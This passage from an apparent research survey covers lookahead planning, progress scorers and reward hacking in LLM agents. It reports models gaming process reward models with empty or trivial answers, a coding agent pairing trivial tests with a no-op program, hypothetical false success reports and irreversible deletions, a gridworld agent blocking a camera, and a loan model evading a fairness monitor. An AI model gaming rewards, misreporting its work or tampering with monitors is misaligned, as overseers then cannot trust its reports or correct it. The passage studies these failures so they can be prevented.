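where P₁ and P₂ are the numbers of parameters in the policy and the scorer, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tokens they process. If both models have 8 billion parameters, and the policy processes 10,000 tokens and the scorer 40,000, the total is 8 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations before final checks, 80% of it for scoring. The survey suggests that 20–30% is usually a good share.

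### Choosing the depth at each step

A planner doesn't need the same depth at every step. Walking across an empty kitchen takes little foresight, while an irreversible action may need much more. Liu and colleagues' Imagine-then-Plan chooses a depth at each step based on the current state and how much of the task remains. In ALFWorld it can choose any depth from 0 to 5.

In the version without training, the language model picks this number from a prompt. In the trained version, a small added layer predicts it. Since expert demonstrations don't say how far the expert looked ahead, the researchers created labels by choosing the depth k that maximizes

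log p(expert's action | state, k imagined steps) − λk.

Suppose the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.30 with no lookahead, 0.50 with one step, 0.70 with two and 0.75 with three, and λ is 0.2. Subtracting λ for each step from the log probability gives −1.20, −0.89, −0.76 and −0.89. The highest value is at two steps, so the label is 2. The third step helps a little, but not enough to offset its penalty. These labels may overstate how useful lookahead is, because the imagined steps follow the expert's own actions and could reveal the action the policy is supposed to predict.

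The table compares methods that don't train the policy, all using Qwen3-8B on 140 ALFWorld tasks. Token use is on a relative scale, where 0 is no lookahead and 1 is always looking ahead the maximum number of steps.

| Method | Success | Relative token cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine-then-Plan | 41.4% | 0.25 |
| RAP, a planner based on Monte Carlo tree search | 28.6% | 0.42 |
| Plain Monte Carlo tree search | 25.0% | 0.39 |
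| Tree of Thoughts | 16.3% | 0.58 |

Tree of Thoughts is a search in which a language model proposes and rates partial solutions. Imagine-then-Plan did better than all three tree searches with less computation, although it imagines only one future at a time and then reflects on it. A more demanding baseline, which uses a similar amount of computation but no world model, generates several candidate actions and chooses among them. It reached 36.4%. Imagine-then-Plan scored five points higher, a difference of seven tasks that could be due to chance.

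The trained version reached 88.6%, but only 71.4% without its final stage of reinforcement learning, barely above the 70.7% of a model trained only to imitate experts. Either the agent had to practise using its imagined futures before they helped, or much of the gain came from the reinforcement learning itself. Lookahead also made the agent slow. The median decision took 14.2 seconds, the median time spent imagining was 7.8 seconds, and one decision in twenty took more than 31.8 seconds.

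### Giving the simulation better facts

Better predictions can also make deeper search worthwhile. *Improving LLM Agent Planning with In-Context Learning via Atomic Fact Augmentation* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2025) introduces LWM-Planner, which learns short facts from its own experience. After each episode, a language model reads what happened and writes down facts that would have helped it predict rewards, such as the location of a hole in the ice in the game FrozenLake. The planner includes these facts in every later prompt that proposes actions, predicts their results or estimates the value of a state.

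The search then works backward from its leaves. For each action, it calculates

Q = predicted reward − step penalty + γ × value of the predicted state,

and takes the value from deeper in the tree, or from the language model if the search has reached its maximum depth. With a depth of three and four actions per state, one decision can require 21 calls to propose actions, 84 to simulate them and 64 to estimate values, for a total of 169. Storing repeated results reduces this number.

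Holt and colleagues connect the facts to the loss through a bound of the form

2ε_sim/(1 − γ) + ε_plan + C·δ_model/(1 − γ)².

Here ε_sim is the error from treating different situations as the same, ε_plan is the error from imperfect search, δ_model is the error in each simulated step, and C is a constant. At a discount of 0.95, the bound multiplies ε_sim by 40 and δ_model by 400C. Facts could reduce both errors. For example, they could include that the mug is cold and what happens if it goes into the cabinet cold. The later conference version, *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (AISTATS 2026), adds a filter that checks whether new facts help with prediction, and presents the theory only as motivation, without formal guarantees.

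The 2025 experiments included an agent that collected facts but did not search. The table gives the total reward over 300 steps in the environment, scaled so that random play scores 0 and LWM-Planner scores 100.

| Task | Facts and search | Facts only | Neither (ReAct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 4×4 | 100 ± 18 | 90 ± 11 | −166 ± 30 |
| CrafterMini, a crafting game | 100 ± 10 | 100 ± 13 | 87 ± 13 |
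| ALFWorld, task A | 100 ± 45 | 22 ± 12 | 59 ± 2 |
| ALFWorld, task B | 100 ± 53 | 68 ± 28 | 56 ± 2 |
| ALFWorld, task C | 100 ± 43 | 54 ± 19 | 64 ± 2 |

In the two games, almost all of the improvement came from facts rather than search. Search mattered more in ALFWorld, where facts alone made the agent worse on two of the three tasks. The ALFWorld results have large uncertainty, and the comparison gives agents equal numbers of real steps but not equal computation. The results therefore support search mainly when real steps are scarce or risky and there is computation to spare for model calls. The conference version also reports that the agent with both facts and search did better than agents that search without facts, which suggests that the two work best together.

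### Training the lookahead into the model

A planner that calls separate models dozens of times per decision uses a lot of compute. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead trained a 2-billion-parameter model to write its own forecast before each action. The forecast describes what is likely to happen and gives the probability that the current plan will succeed, which serves as a Q-value in words. This method needs a longer response at each step but no separate world model or scorer.

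In the first attempts, models that learned from example forecasts late in training copied the format but often made false predictions, a problem termed the "format-capability gap." These models averaged 37.4% on seven sets of search questions, compared with 38.2% for models trained without forecasts.

The researchers therefore added forecasts to a much earlier stage of training, which used 200 billion tokens of agent behaviour. A language model was shown how each episode continued, then wrote the forecast and estimated the probability of success, because measuring that probability would have taken too many repeated attempts. After this stage, training on the forecast format raised the average from 39.9% to 41.8%.

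Reinforcement learning then corrected the guesses. If the model states a probability q and the outcome I is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the forecast earns

I − (q − I)².

A forecast of q = 0.8 earns 0.96 after a success and −0.64 after a failure. The expected reward is highest when q equals the true chance of success, so overconfidence and excessive caution both lower it. A second reward depends on whether key terms in the forecast appear in what actually happens.

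The complete method averaged 50.6% on the search questions, compared with 48.7% for a model with the same early training that predicted future states but not the probability of success. On three years of AIME problems, the averages were 29.5% and 27.7%. These gains are consistent but small, and they can't be attributed to the probability alone because the reinforcement learning also differed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the forecasting model scored 49.1% on the search questions.

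The method also does less than a tree search, because the model predicts the result of one plan without systematically comparing it with others. The model's stated probability is also part of the reward for its actions, so the approach depends on training not distorting the forecasts.

### Searching the web

Web agents test these ideas where pages can be long and every visit takes time. Most of the agents below search by visiting real pages and going back, which avoids the world model's errors but works only for actions they can undo.

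The usual test is WebArena, a collection of tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a code repository. *Branch-and-Browse* (2025) reports that a 2024 tree-search agent by Koh and colleagues completed 19.2% of WebArena tasks with GPT-4o. *Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents* (2025) reports that, on a related benchmark with images, the same agent sampled 20 times at each step, searched up to five steps ahead and made further calls to GPT-4o to estimate values. An agent that reused lessons from earlier tasks did better on that benchmark with far fewer tokens.

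Later search agents were much more effective with the same language model. *WebOperator* (2025) reports a success rate of 54.6% with a budget of 20 search steps, compared with 35.8% for Branch-and-Browse and 37.2% for WebPilot, another tree-search agent. With 10 steps, its success rate was 42.7%, so doubling the budget added about 12 points. But it outperformed both other agents even with 10 steps, which shows that the search method matters as well as the amount of search.

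The gains aren't universal. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026) organizes a task as a tree of alternative plans and required subtasks. With the Kimi-K2 model, it succeeded on 40.1% of 281 WebArena tasks, compared with 39.9% for AgentOccam, a simpler baseline agent. The difference is less than one task, and the tree-based agent took longer on average.

Even without search, web tasks use many tokens. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a plain agent using the Qwen3.6-27B model took about 59,000 tokens per shopping task, 90,000 per forum task and 130,000 per task on a shop's administration pages. If a search made the agent process four times as much text, an average shopping task would take about 235,000 tokens. Reusing lessons instead of searching doesn't always save tokens. Three methods that added stored skills or memories used more tokens than the plain agent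 and had lower average success rates on all three kinds of task.

The plain agent's success rates also show how much depends on the underlying model. It succeeded on 50.7% of the administration tasks, close to WebOperator's 55.0% with the older GPT-4o. On the forum tasks, it succeeded on only 44.3%, while WebOperator succeeded on 76.4%. The two agents differ in more than their models and search, so the comparison is rough. A direct test would give a current model the same token budget with and without search.

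## How progress scores misjudge, and what search and training do to the errors

A planner picks the plans with the highest scores, and training makes high-scoring actions more common. Both favour plans and actions that the scorer overrates, so a scorer that is accurate for most states can still steer an agent toward the few whose scores are much too high.

### Five kinds of error

The episodes below are hypothetical, and each isolates one error.

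A progress score that measures how closely a page's wording matches the goal can rise when the agent has achieved nothing. Suppose an agent has to book a refundable flight to Oslo. When it opens a help page titled "How to book a refundable flight to Oslo", the score rises from 0.3 to 0.8, although the agent hasn't chosen a flight. The page it needs, a list of departure times, scores only 0.4 because it contains few of the goal's words.

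A scorer can also rate a state highly because the agent has done a lot of work, even if that work has achieved little. Suppose a coding agent is repairing a program that fails a test. After 30 steps it has read 25 files and changed nine, and the test still fails with the original error message. A scorer trained on expert runs might rate this state at 0.75, because experts who had done this much work were usually three-quarters of the way through. Labels that rise evenly with each expert step, like most of those in Shen and colleagues' benchmark, would make this error more likely.

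Sometimes a necessary step looks like a setback, as in the Sussman anomaly. An agent that has to move an online shop to a new database must first take the shop offline. This lowers its progress score from 0.5 to 0.2 because customers can no longer buy anything. An agent that looks only one step ahead leaves the shop running and never starts the move.

Irreversible damage may not affect the score. Suppose an agent has to combine two customer lists and remove the duplicates. It deletes every entry with a repeated name, including entries for different people who share a name, and keeps no copy. The new list contains no duplicates, so the scorer rates it 0.95. The agent can no longer produce a complete list, so its true chance of success is zero.

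Finally, a scorer may accept the agent's own report of success. For example, an agent might try to email an invoice, get an error from the mail program, and still write "I sent the invoice" in its notes. If the scorer reads the notes as well as the program's replies, it may give full marks. StateFactory requires every entry in its state description to cite an observation, which would prevent this error as long as the agent's own messages don't count as observations.

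When a scorer underrates a detour, the planner may miss a good plan. Overrating is more dangerous because a larger search finds more overrated plans.

### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose a planner compares ten plans that are all worth 0.5. The scorer adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the ten probably has a positive error. The highest score averages 0.65, which is 0.15 too high.

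| Plans compared | Average error in the winning score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.06 |
| 10 | +0.15 |
| 100 | +0.25 |
| 1,000 | +0.32 |

These plans are equally good, so the planner loses nothing by picking any of them. It can still make a mistake when it compares the winning score with a more reliable number. For example, if asking a person for help would succeed 60% of the time, the agent should ask, but a plan with a score of 0.65 looks better.

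Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, use this effect to estimate how wide a beam search should be. They assume that one of n candidates is correct and that its true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ. If σ is the standard deviation of the errors, the best wrong candidate gains about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) from being the luckiest of many. The correct candidate has only one chance and gains nothing on average. Setting the two sides equal gives the largest useful number of candidates:

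n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

For a gap of 0.2 and an error of 0.1, the limit is about 8. Halving the error to 0.05 raises the limit to about 3,000, so improving the scorer can help far more than any change to the search.

The formula is more pessimistic than it looks, as Dalal and colleagues acknowledge. With eight candidates and the same gap and error, the correct one still wins 71% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. The model also assumes that only one candidate is correct, however many the planner generates. If the share of good candidates stays constant and all errors follow the same normal distribution, a higher score indicates a better plan on average, so generating more candidates can't lower the expected quality of the winner.

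A wider search picks worse plans only if the errors are uneven, with a few bad plans scoring far too high. Suppose 40% of an agent's plans would succeed, 58% would fail in an ordinary way, and 2% would fail but end with a false report of success. The scorer ranks the false reports first, the successful plans second and the ordinary failures last. The top-scoring of n plans succeeds if none ends with a false report and at least one is successful, which has probability 0.98ⁿ − 0.58ⁿ.

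| Plans compared | Chance that the winner succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 62% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 30 | 55% |
| 100 | 13% |

The first few additional plans help because they make it likely that at least one would succeed. After that, more plans mainly raise the chance of a false report. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives general conditions under which selecting too strongly on an imperfect reward must lower performance, and proposes a method for tuning selection strength.

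### Measurements on search

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured this rise and fall with a reward model that scores complete responses. A 3-billion-parameter language model wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and the reward model picked one. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On a harder set of mixed reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

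Process reward models (PRMs) also guide search before a solution is complete. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared PRM-guided beam search with repeated sampling, in which the model writes complete solutions independently. They measured how often at least one solution was correct. The table shows the difference in percentage points for one 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, where a positive number means beam search did better.

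| Problems | 1 solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, with no level 4 problems in training | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, with no level 5 problems in training | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Beam search was better when it returned one solution but much worse when it returned 32, usually because the scorer dropped every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer. In a search guided by estimated chances of success instead of a PRM, such errors accounted for 77–89% of failures. Choosing among partial solutions partly at random reduced the problem and improved the selection by up to 12 percentage points.

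A system still has to choose one of the 32 solutions, so these results don't show what a user would receive. The measure also favours independent attempts, which tend to be more varied than solutions that share a beginning. The researchers suspect that noisy training labels weakened their PRM.

Dalal and colleagues measured the accuracy of the answer itself and found that wider PRM-guided search improved it. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on almost 6,000 questions. The search kept between one and four partial solutions and generated up to 16 candidates at each step. The table compares a PRM with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the generated text is under the model's own probabilities.

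| Model | Change from width 1 to 4 with a PRM | Change with perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +3.4 points | +0.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +6.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Mistral-7B | +8.9 points | −3.9 points |

The two drops are each less than 1.5 times their standard error, so they are only suggestive, but the contrast between the scorers is clear. Perplexity was a poor guide because it sometimes barely separated the top candidates. In one subject, the two highest scores were less than 0.1 apart in 44% of selections. The experiment stopped at a width of four because wider searches took too much computing time, so it doesn't show whether the PRM would also fail at greater widths.

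Wider search can keep helping if checking also improves. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro generated many answers and used repeated verification to choose among them. The largest gains came from increasing both the number of answers and the number of checks. With 50 verification attempts, accuracy rose with the number of answers even on the subset of questions for which the model had produced at least one correct answer, which means that selection itself improved.

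### When the score becomes the reward

Training an agent on the winners of a search makes the winners' mistakes more common. In the example with false reports, suppose the agent generates five plans for each task and learns to imitate the winner. A false report wins 9.6% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵). If the agent then produces false reports at that rate, they win 40% of the time in the next round and 92% in the one after.

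Language-based rewards caused problems before language agents became common. In *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) trained agents to play Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, and gave them extra rewards when their behaviour matched written instructions. If the instruction is "cut down the tree", cutting down something else matches the action but not the object. Reward models that reduce the comparison to one number tend to give such partial matches some credit, and they may ignore the order of events.

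In Huang and colleagues' analysis, the strength of the push toward successful behaviour is proportional to the difference between the rewards for success and for a partial match. If the reward for success is 1, giving a partial match 0.5 instead of 0 halves that push. In the experiments, the language rewards helped a basic algorithm that rarely got through the rooms by itself, but they slowed learning compared with an algorithm that already explored well. The researchers concluded that earlier successes with such rewards were due in large part to weak baselines.

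DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 also called process rewards an unsuccessful attempt, according to *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025). *Stop Summation* cites the same paper on the danger that a model will exploit rewards produced by a neural network.

The experiments produced three kinds of reward hacking. Some models wrote plausible preliminary thoughts but never solved the problem. Others put everything in a single long step. Still others replied with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model's score for each step did not depend on whether more steps followed, so a harmless remark could earn a high score even when it was the entire answer.

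In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems using only PRM scores as rewards. With a PRM from Skywork, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With a PRM from Qwen, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to output only a statement that it would solve the problem step by step. This scored highly because the Qwen PRM checks for the first mistake, and a response without any mathematics contains no mistakes.

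To test whether Skywork's PRM was rewarding style, the researchers then had another language model reword the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after. Rewording lowered it to 0.472, so style accounted for 43% of the gain. The rest survived rewording, but that doesn't mean the reasoning was correct. The small model could solve almost none of these problems even before training, so the experiment is a poor test of whether PRM rewards can improve reasoning on easier tasks.

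How a PRM was trained can affect how a language model exploits it. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a language model trained with a supervised PRM produced empty or nonsensical responses, while one trained with an unsupervised PRM produced only a single step. The researchers then trained another PRM on step labels generated by the unsupervised one. The trivial responses disappeared, but the language model still exploited the score by putting its full solution in one long step.

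Household tasks in ALFWorld provide more direct evidence about agents. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter agent with a PRM that had learned from 10,000 episodes to estimate the chance of success after each action. (This system, AgentPRM, is unrelated to Xi and colleagues' system of the same name.) As training continued, the PRM's scores kept rising while the agent's actual success rate fell from 82% to 70%.

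Training with a PRM doesn't always fail. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) used one that writes out its reasoning before judging each step. A model trained with this reward averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training with the correct answers. Training with a version of the PRM that gave judgments without reasoning produced an average of 44.1%. The reward in these runs combined a single verdict on the finished solution with a check of its format. The result supports having the PRM read every step before judging the whole solution, but it isn't evidence for rewarding the model separately for each step.

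Rahman and colleagues also tested a reward that was 60% verdict and 40% the share of steps judged correct. Padding a solution with trivial but correct steps can raise this reward without fixing any errors. A failed solution with one wrong step out of five earns 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32, and adding 15 such steps raises that to 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38.

### Rewards that language models write as code

A language model can also write the reward function, as in the May 2026 study *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. In one of its tests, a small neural network has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a grid world. Without additional rewards, the network succeeded 2.3% of the time. With reward functions that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in a single attempt, it succeeded 58.3% of the time on average. The standard deviation was 47 points, so most functions worked either very well or hardly at all.

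Two problems recurred. Some functions got details of the environment wrong, such as the number for an action. Others gave so many small bonuses that the total outweighed the final reward. With one function that gave 0.02 for every forward step, the agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time.

Such bonuses favour longer episodes. Suppose the final reward is 1, the discount is 0.99, each forward step earns a bonus of 0.02, and the agent is one forward step from the goal. Finishing now earns 1 + 0.02 = 1.02. If the agent can take a forward step elsewhere and still be one step from the goal, finishing one step later earns 0.02 + 0.99 × 1.02 ≈ 1.03. The same comparison applies at the next step, so the agent never has a reason to finish. If it keeps taking such steps, its total discounted bonus approaches 0.02/0.01 = 2.

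Discounting shrinks the final reward by about 0.01 for each step of delay here, so any bonus above roughly that amount makes waiting worthwhile. Without a discount, even the smallest bonus would make waiting worthwhile, as in the earlier example of lingering at the cabinet.

The study's remedy is to debug the reward function. After a short trial run, a program checks whether the agent earns a high reward but rarely succeeds. If so, the program sends a warning to the language model, which rewrites the function. Up to three rounds of this raised success on the door task to 97.6%. On a harder task with a corridor, success rose from 31.2% to 86.7%.

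Much of the improvement came from telling the language model which mistakes to avoid. When the prompt listed common mistakes without diagnosing the particular function, success was 87.6% on the door task and 70.7% on the corridor task. The remaining differences were not statistically significant. Newer models also needed less help. Given full documentation and the list of mistakes, Claude Opus 5 reached 91.1% on the door task without revision, and DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 99.5%.

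The automatic check can also make the reward worse. Simulated running tasks have no final success to measure, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and reported reward hacking every time. In response, the language model removed useful parts of the reward.

### Keeping a final check

Checking the actual result can expose scores that have stopped tracking success. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues supplied correct answers for 10% of their training problems and relied on the PRM for the rest. Adding these answers raised their main model's average on five benchmarks from 49.3% to 53.3%. Most of that gain came from one contest with 40 problems, but two other models gained 2 and 3 points. The main model averaged 48.3% with every answer checked and no PRM, so a few checks combined with frequent scores worked at least as well.

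Checking the final answer doesn't make every progress score safe to train on. Rewarding the sum of the step scores made training collapse after 25 steps, with or without the checks. In another run with stronger process rewards, the answer checker began to accept long, repetitive solutions because their final answers were correct. The model learned to repeat itself, and performance collapsed within five updates.

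A check can also miss the same errors as the scorer. A program that only looks for duplicates would approve the customer list with missing people. A check on an agent's work has to cover what should stay unchanged as well as what should change.

### Averaging several scores

Averaging several scores for each plan helps when their errors are independent. With 16 scores per plan, a typical error of 0.1 shrinks to 0.025. The highest score among 100 equally good plans is then too high by an average of 0.06, down from 0.25.

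Rahman and colleagues applied a similar idea to training labels. They had a language model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. The labels matched the researchers' judgments on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check. A PRM trained on these labels scored 67.5 on a test of finding mistakes, up from 63.9. This score balances accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions.

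Averaging does not remove errors that all the scorers share. If half of the variance in the example is common to all 16 scores, the averaged error is still 0.073, and the inflation among 100 plans is 0.18. If every scorer accepted the same false report, averaging would not reduce the resulting error at all. Choudhury trained several PRMs on different parts of the data to detect reward hacking, but their scores all kept rising during training. Their agreement therefore did not show that the agent was still improving.

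### Penalising uncertainty

Another approach is to distrust the scorer on unfamiliar inputs. Yu, Wu and Block trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. Its prediction error tends to be larger on unusual ones, so they subtract this error from the reward:

adjusted score = reward − λ × prediction error

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows peak accuracy and the accuracy with 512 answers. The researchers trained the network only on GSM8K.

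| Test | Reward only | Reward and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| Mixed reasoning | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline, but on the two harder tests, ignoring the reward and picking the most typical answer worked better still. Part of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model's first choice among 1,000 answers was long and wrong and lacked the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place.

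Preferring typical behaviour could mislead an agent. Taking a shop offline may be rare in the training data, so the penalty for unusual behaviour could make it look even worse when it is a necessary detour. A false report in ordinary language may look completely familiar and go unpenalised. The experiments tested only the choice among finished answers, not planning or training.

### Relabelling the agent's new behaviour

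Labels go out of date as the agent changes, so in each of three rounds Choudhury collected 10,000 new episodes, trained a new PRM on their outcomes and then continued training the agent. The success rate on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1%. Choudhury also limited how much the agent could change in each round.

The new labels may not account for all of these gains, because the agent also received more training in each round. However, the drop from 82% to 70% shows that more training on the same PRM can do harm. The agent can still exploit each new PRM until the next round, so designers have to watch the real success rate and stop training in time. Relabelling also requires thousands of new episodes with known outcomes, which are hard to collect outside a simulator.

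### Letting the weakest step decide

Adding up step scores rewards a model for including many high-scoring steps. Suppose a solution has three preliminary thoughts scored 0.8 each, followed by a wrong calculation scored −0.5. The total is 1.9, so the solution looks good despite the mistake. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues instead use the lowest score, −0.5. Every step up to and including the worst one receives this value, and later steps receive nothing.

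When training used summed scores, the model's average benchmark result fell from 39.5% to around 30% by step 80. Training remained stable for more than 200 steps when the weakest step determined the score, and the best version reached 49.3%. Reward hacking still appeared at step 270 unless the researchers added final checks.

Because the rule uses the lowest step score, adding a step can lower a response's score but never raise it, so the safest response is a short one with no errors. This is consistent with the empty and irrelevant answers that appeared late in training. Tiwari and colleagues also used the lowest step score with the Qwen PRM, and their model soon produced only one harmless sentence.

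The rule also suits scores for step correctness better than scores for progress. A PRM that judges whether each step is correct can give high scores throughout a good solution, but a value function normally gives its lowest score at the start. In the mug task that starting score is 0.53, so every successful plan would have the same minimum, however efficient it was. An agent using progress scores would do better to look for the largest drop between neighbouring steps, although that could still penalise a necessary detour.

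## Rewarding an overseer's forecast instead of the outcome

Final checks and fresh labels protect against reward hacking only if someone can recognize a bad result. People can tell whether a hot mug is in a cabinet or whether a customer list is missing names. On harder tasks, an agent trained on distant outcomes may learn a strategy that its overseers (whoever supplies the reward, such as people or another AI model) can't judge, and the agent may influence the evidence they would use.

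*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only later that it was brilliant. The rules of Go determine who wins, so a winning strategy is good even if it baffles people. But when the reward only approximates what people want, a baffling strategy may earn a high reward because it is good or because it exploits a flaw in the reward, and the overseers may not know which.

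The Google DeepMind researchers propose rewarding the agent with an overseer's forecast of how useful each step will be, without waiting to see the outcome. Other work in this literature uses progress scores because the outcome comes too late. Here, designers would prefer the forecast even if the outcome were available, because they don't trust their measure of it.

### Hacking in one step and in several

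In single-step reward hacking, the agent earns a high reward with one undesired action, such as telling users what they want to hear. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent earns a high return with an undesired strategy that takes several steps, at least two of which are necessary for the return but not sufficient individually. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment.

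Suppose a coding agent has to write tests for a sorting program and then write the program. It could write a test that uses an already sorted list, which is correct but too easy. It could then write a useless program that returns its input unchanged. A good test would expose the program, but the program passes the easy test, so the agent earns full marks.

Farquhar and colleagues expect multi-step hacks to be harder to catch than single-step ones. There are more possible sequences than single actions, early steps can weaken the checks on later ones, and a long plan can lead to situations no one has seen before. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward once they notice bad behaviour. That works only if they notice the behaviour, find a fix and replace the agent before it does serious damage.

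### Optimizing one step at a time

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximizes

r(s,a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at later steps. The proposed method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), drops the later rewards and maximizes

rᴵ(s,a) + rᴬ(s,a).

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The agent optimizes over a short horizon, but it can still learn to carry out long tasks because the approval takes later effects into account.

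Suppose that in the coding example thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.10 for being correct, and the overseer adds 0.05 for thorough ones. The agent's program would later pass 70% of the tests if they were thorough and all of them if they were trivial.

| Tests | Immediate reward | Approval | Later reward | Ordinary total | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
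| Trivial | 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.10 |

Approval alone doesn't solve the problem, because an ordinary agent that receives it still earns more reward by choosing trivial tests. The agent stops choosing them only when training also stops passing the program's reward back to the tests.

MONA trains an agent with one-step scoring, using the overseer's forecast in place of a value function. Heuristic-guided reinforcement learning has the same form when it relies entirely on its heuristic. The guarantees for exact values still apply, so approval based on optimal values yields an optimal agent, and approval based on an expert's values yields an agent at least as good as the expert. Unlike potential-based shaping, which preserves the best policy under the original reward, MONA is meant for cases where that policy is a reward hack.

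Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA narrows what an agent has an incentive to control. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect that thing and, through it, the quantity the agent maximizes. An ordinary agent's action affects the next state, which affects later states and their rewards, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. Under MONA, later rewards don't count toward the current action, so the agent has an incentive to control only the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval. It therefore gains nothing by preparing a hack for later, but it still gains by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good.

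The idea goes back to approval-directed agents, proposed by Paul Christiano in 2014 and cited by Farquhar and colleagues as having a similar aim. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each action after long consideration, then takes the highest-rated one. In chess, it would play the move that looks best to the overseer, even if it could find a stronger one. In return, mistakes in the setup should do less harm, because a careless overseer would produce a careless agent, while an agent given a slightly wrong goal might work against the people who gave it.

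### Three experiments

The coding example comes from an experiment with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and 649 short Python problems. The model first wrote ten tests for each problem, and a frozen copy of it rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The model then wrote a program and was rewarded mainly for the share of its own tests that the program passed, with a small penalty for length. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the program's reward also reinforced the choice of tests.

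The researchers ran each method with ten random seeds. Ordinary training achieved a higher measured reward than MONA, but its programs did worse on high-quality tests that the agent hadn't written. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained agent answered a sorting problem with a program that returned its input unchanged and ten copies of the same test, which used the numbers 1 to 5 already in order. The length penalty encouraged this, because leaving out the sorting saved eight characters and reduced the penalty by 0.016. The MONA agent sorted the list. Both agents tried multi-step hacks during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

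The overseer in this experiment gave no credit for thorough tests. MONA therefore removed the reason to write trivial tests without adding a reason to write good ones, so the result may depend on what the model tended to write before training. The researchers had also told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve much, and they believe this affected its learning in subtle ways.

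In a second experiment, which used loan applications, ordinary training produced decisions that depended on applicants' nationality, despite a monitor meant to prevent this. Training with MONA did not produce such decisions.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, allowed longer plans. An agent on a 4×4 grid has to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. Each box earns a reward of 1, and each step subtracts 0.01. The reward for a second box offsets the penalty for 100 extra steps, and episodes last at most 50, so tampering earns more reward whenever the agent can manage it.

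To simulate the overseer's approval, the researchers calculated the value function of a policy that pushes in only one box, then added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer. They also varied the optimization horizon, the number of steps whose rewards the agent considers. With accurate forecasts and a horizon of one step, the agent did what the designers intended. Longer horizons led to tampering. Noisier forecasts made the agent fail more often at short horizons, so it needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon at which it usually completed the task without tampering.

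Without any approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but it tampered less than with very noisy approval, so a bad forecast can be less safe than none. How far ahead the agent can safely plan also depends on the hack. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could plan further ahead before it tampered.

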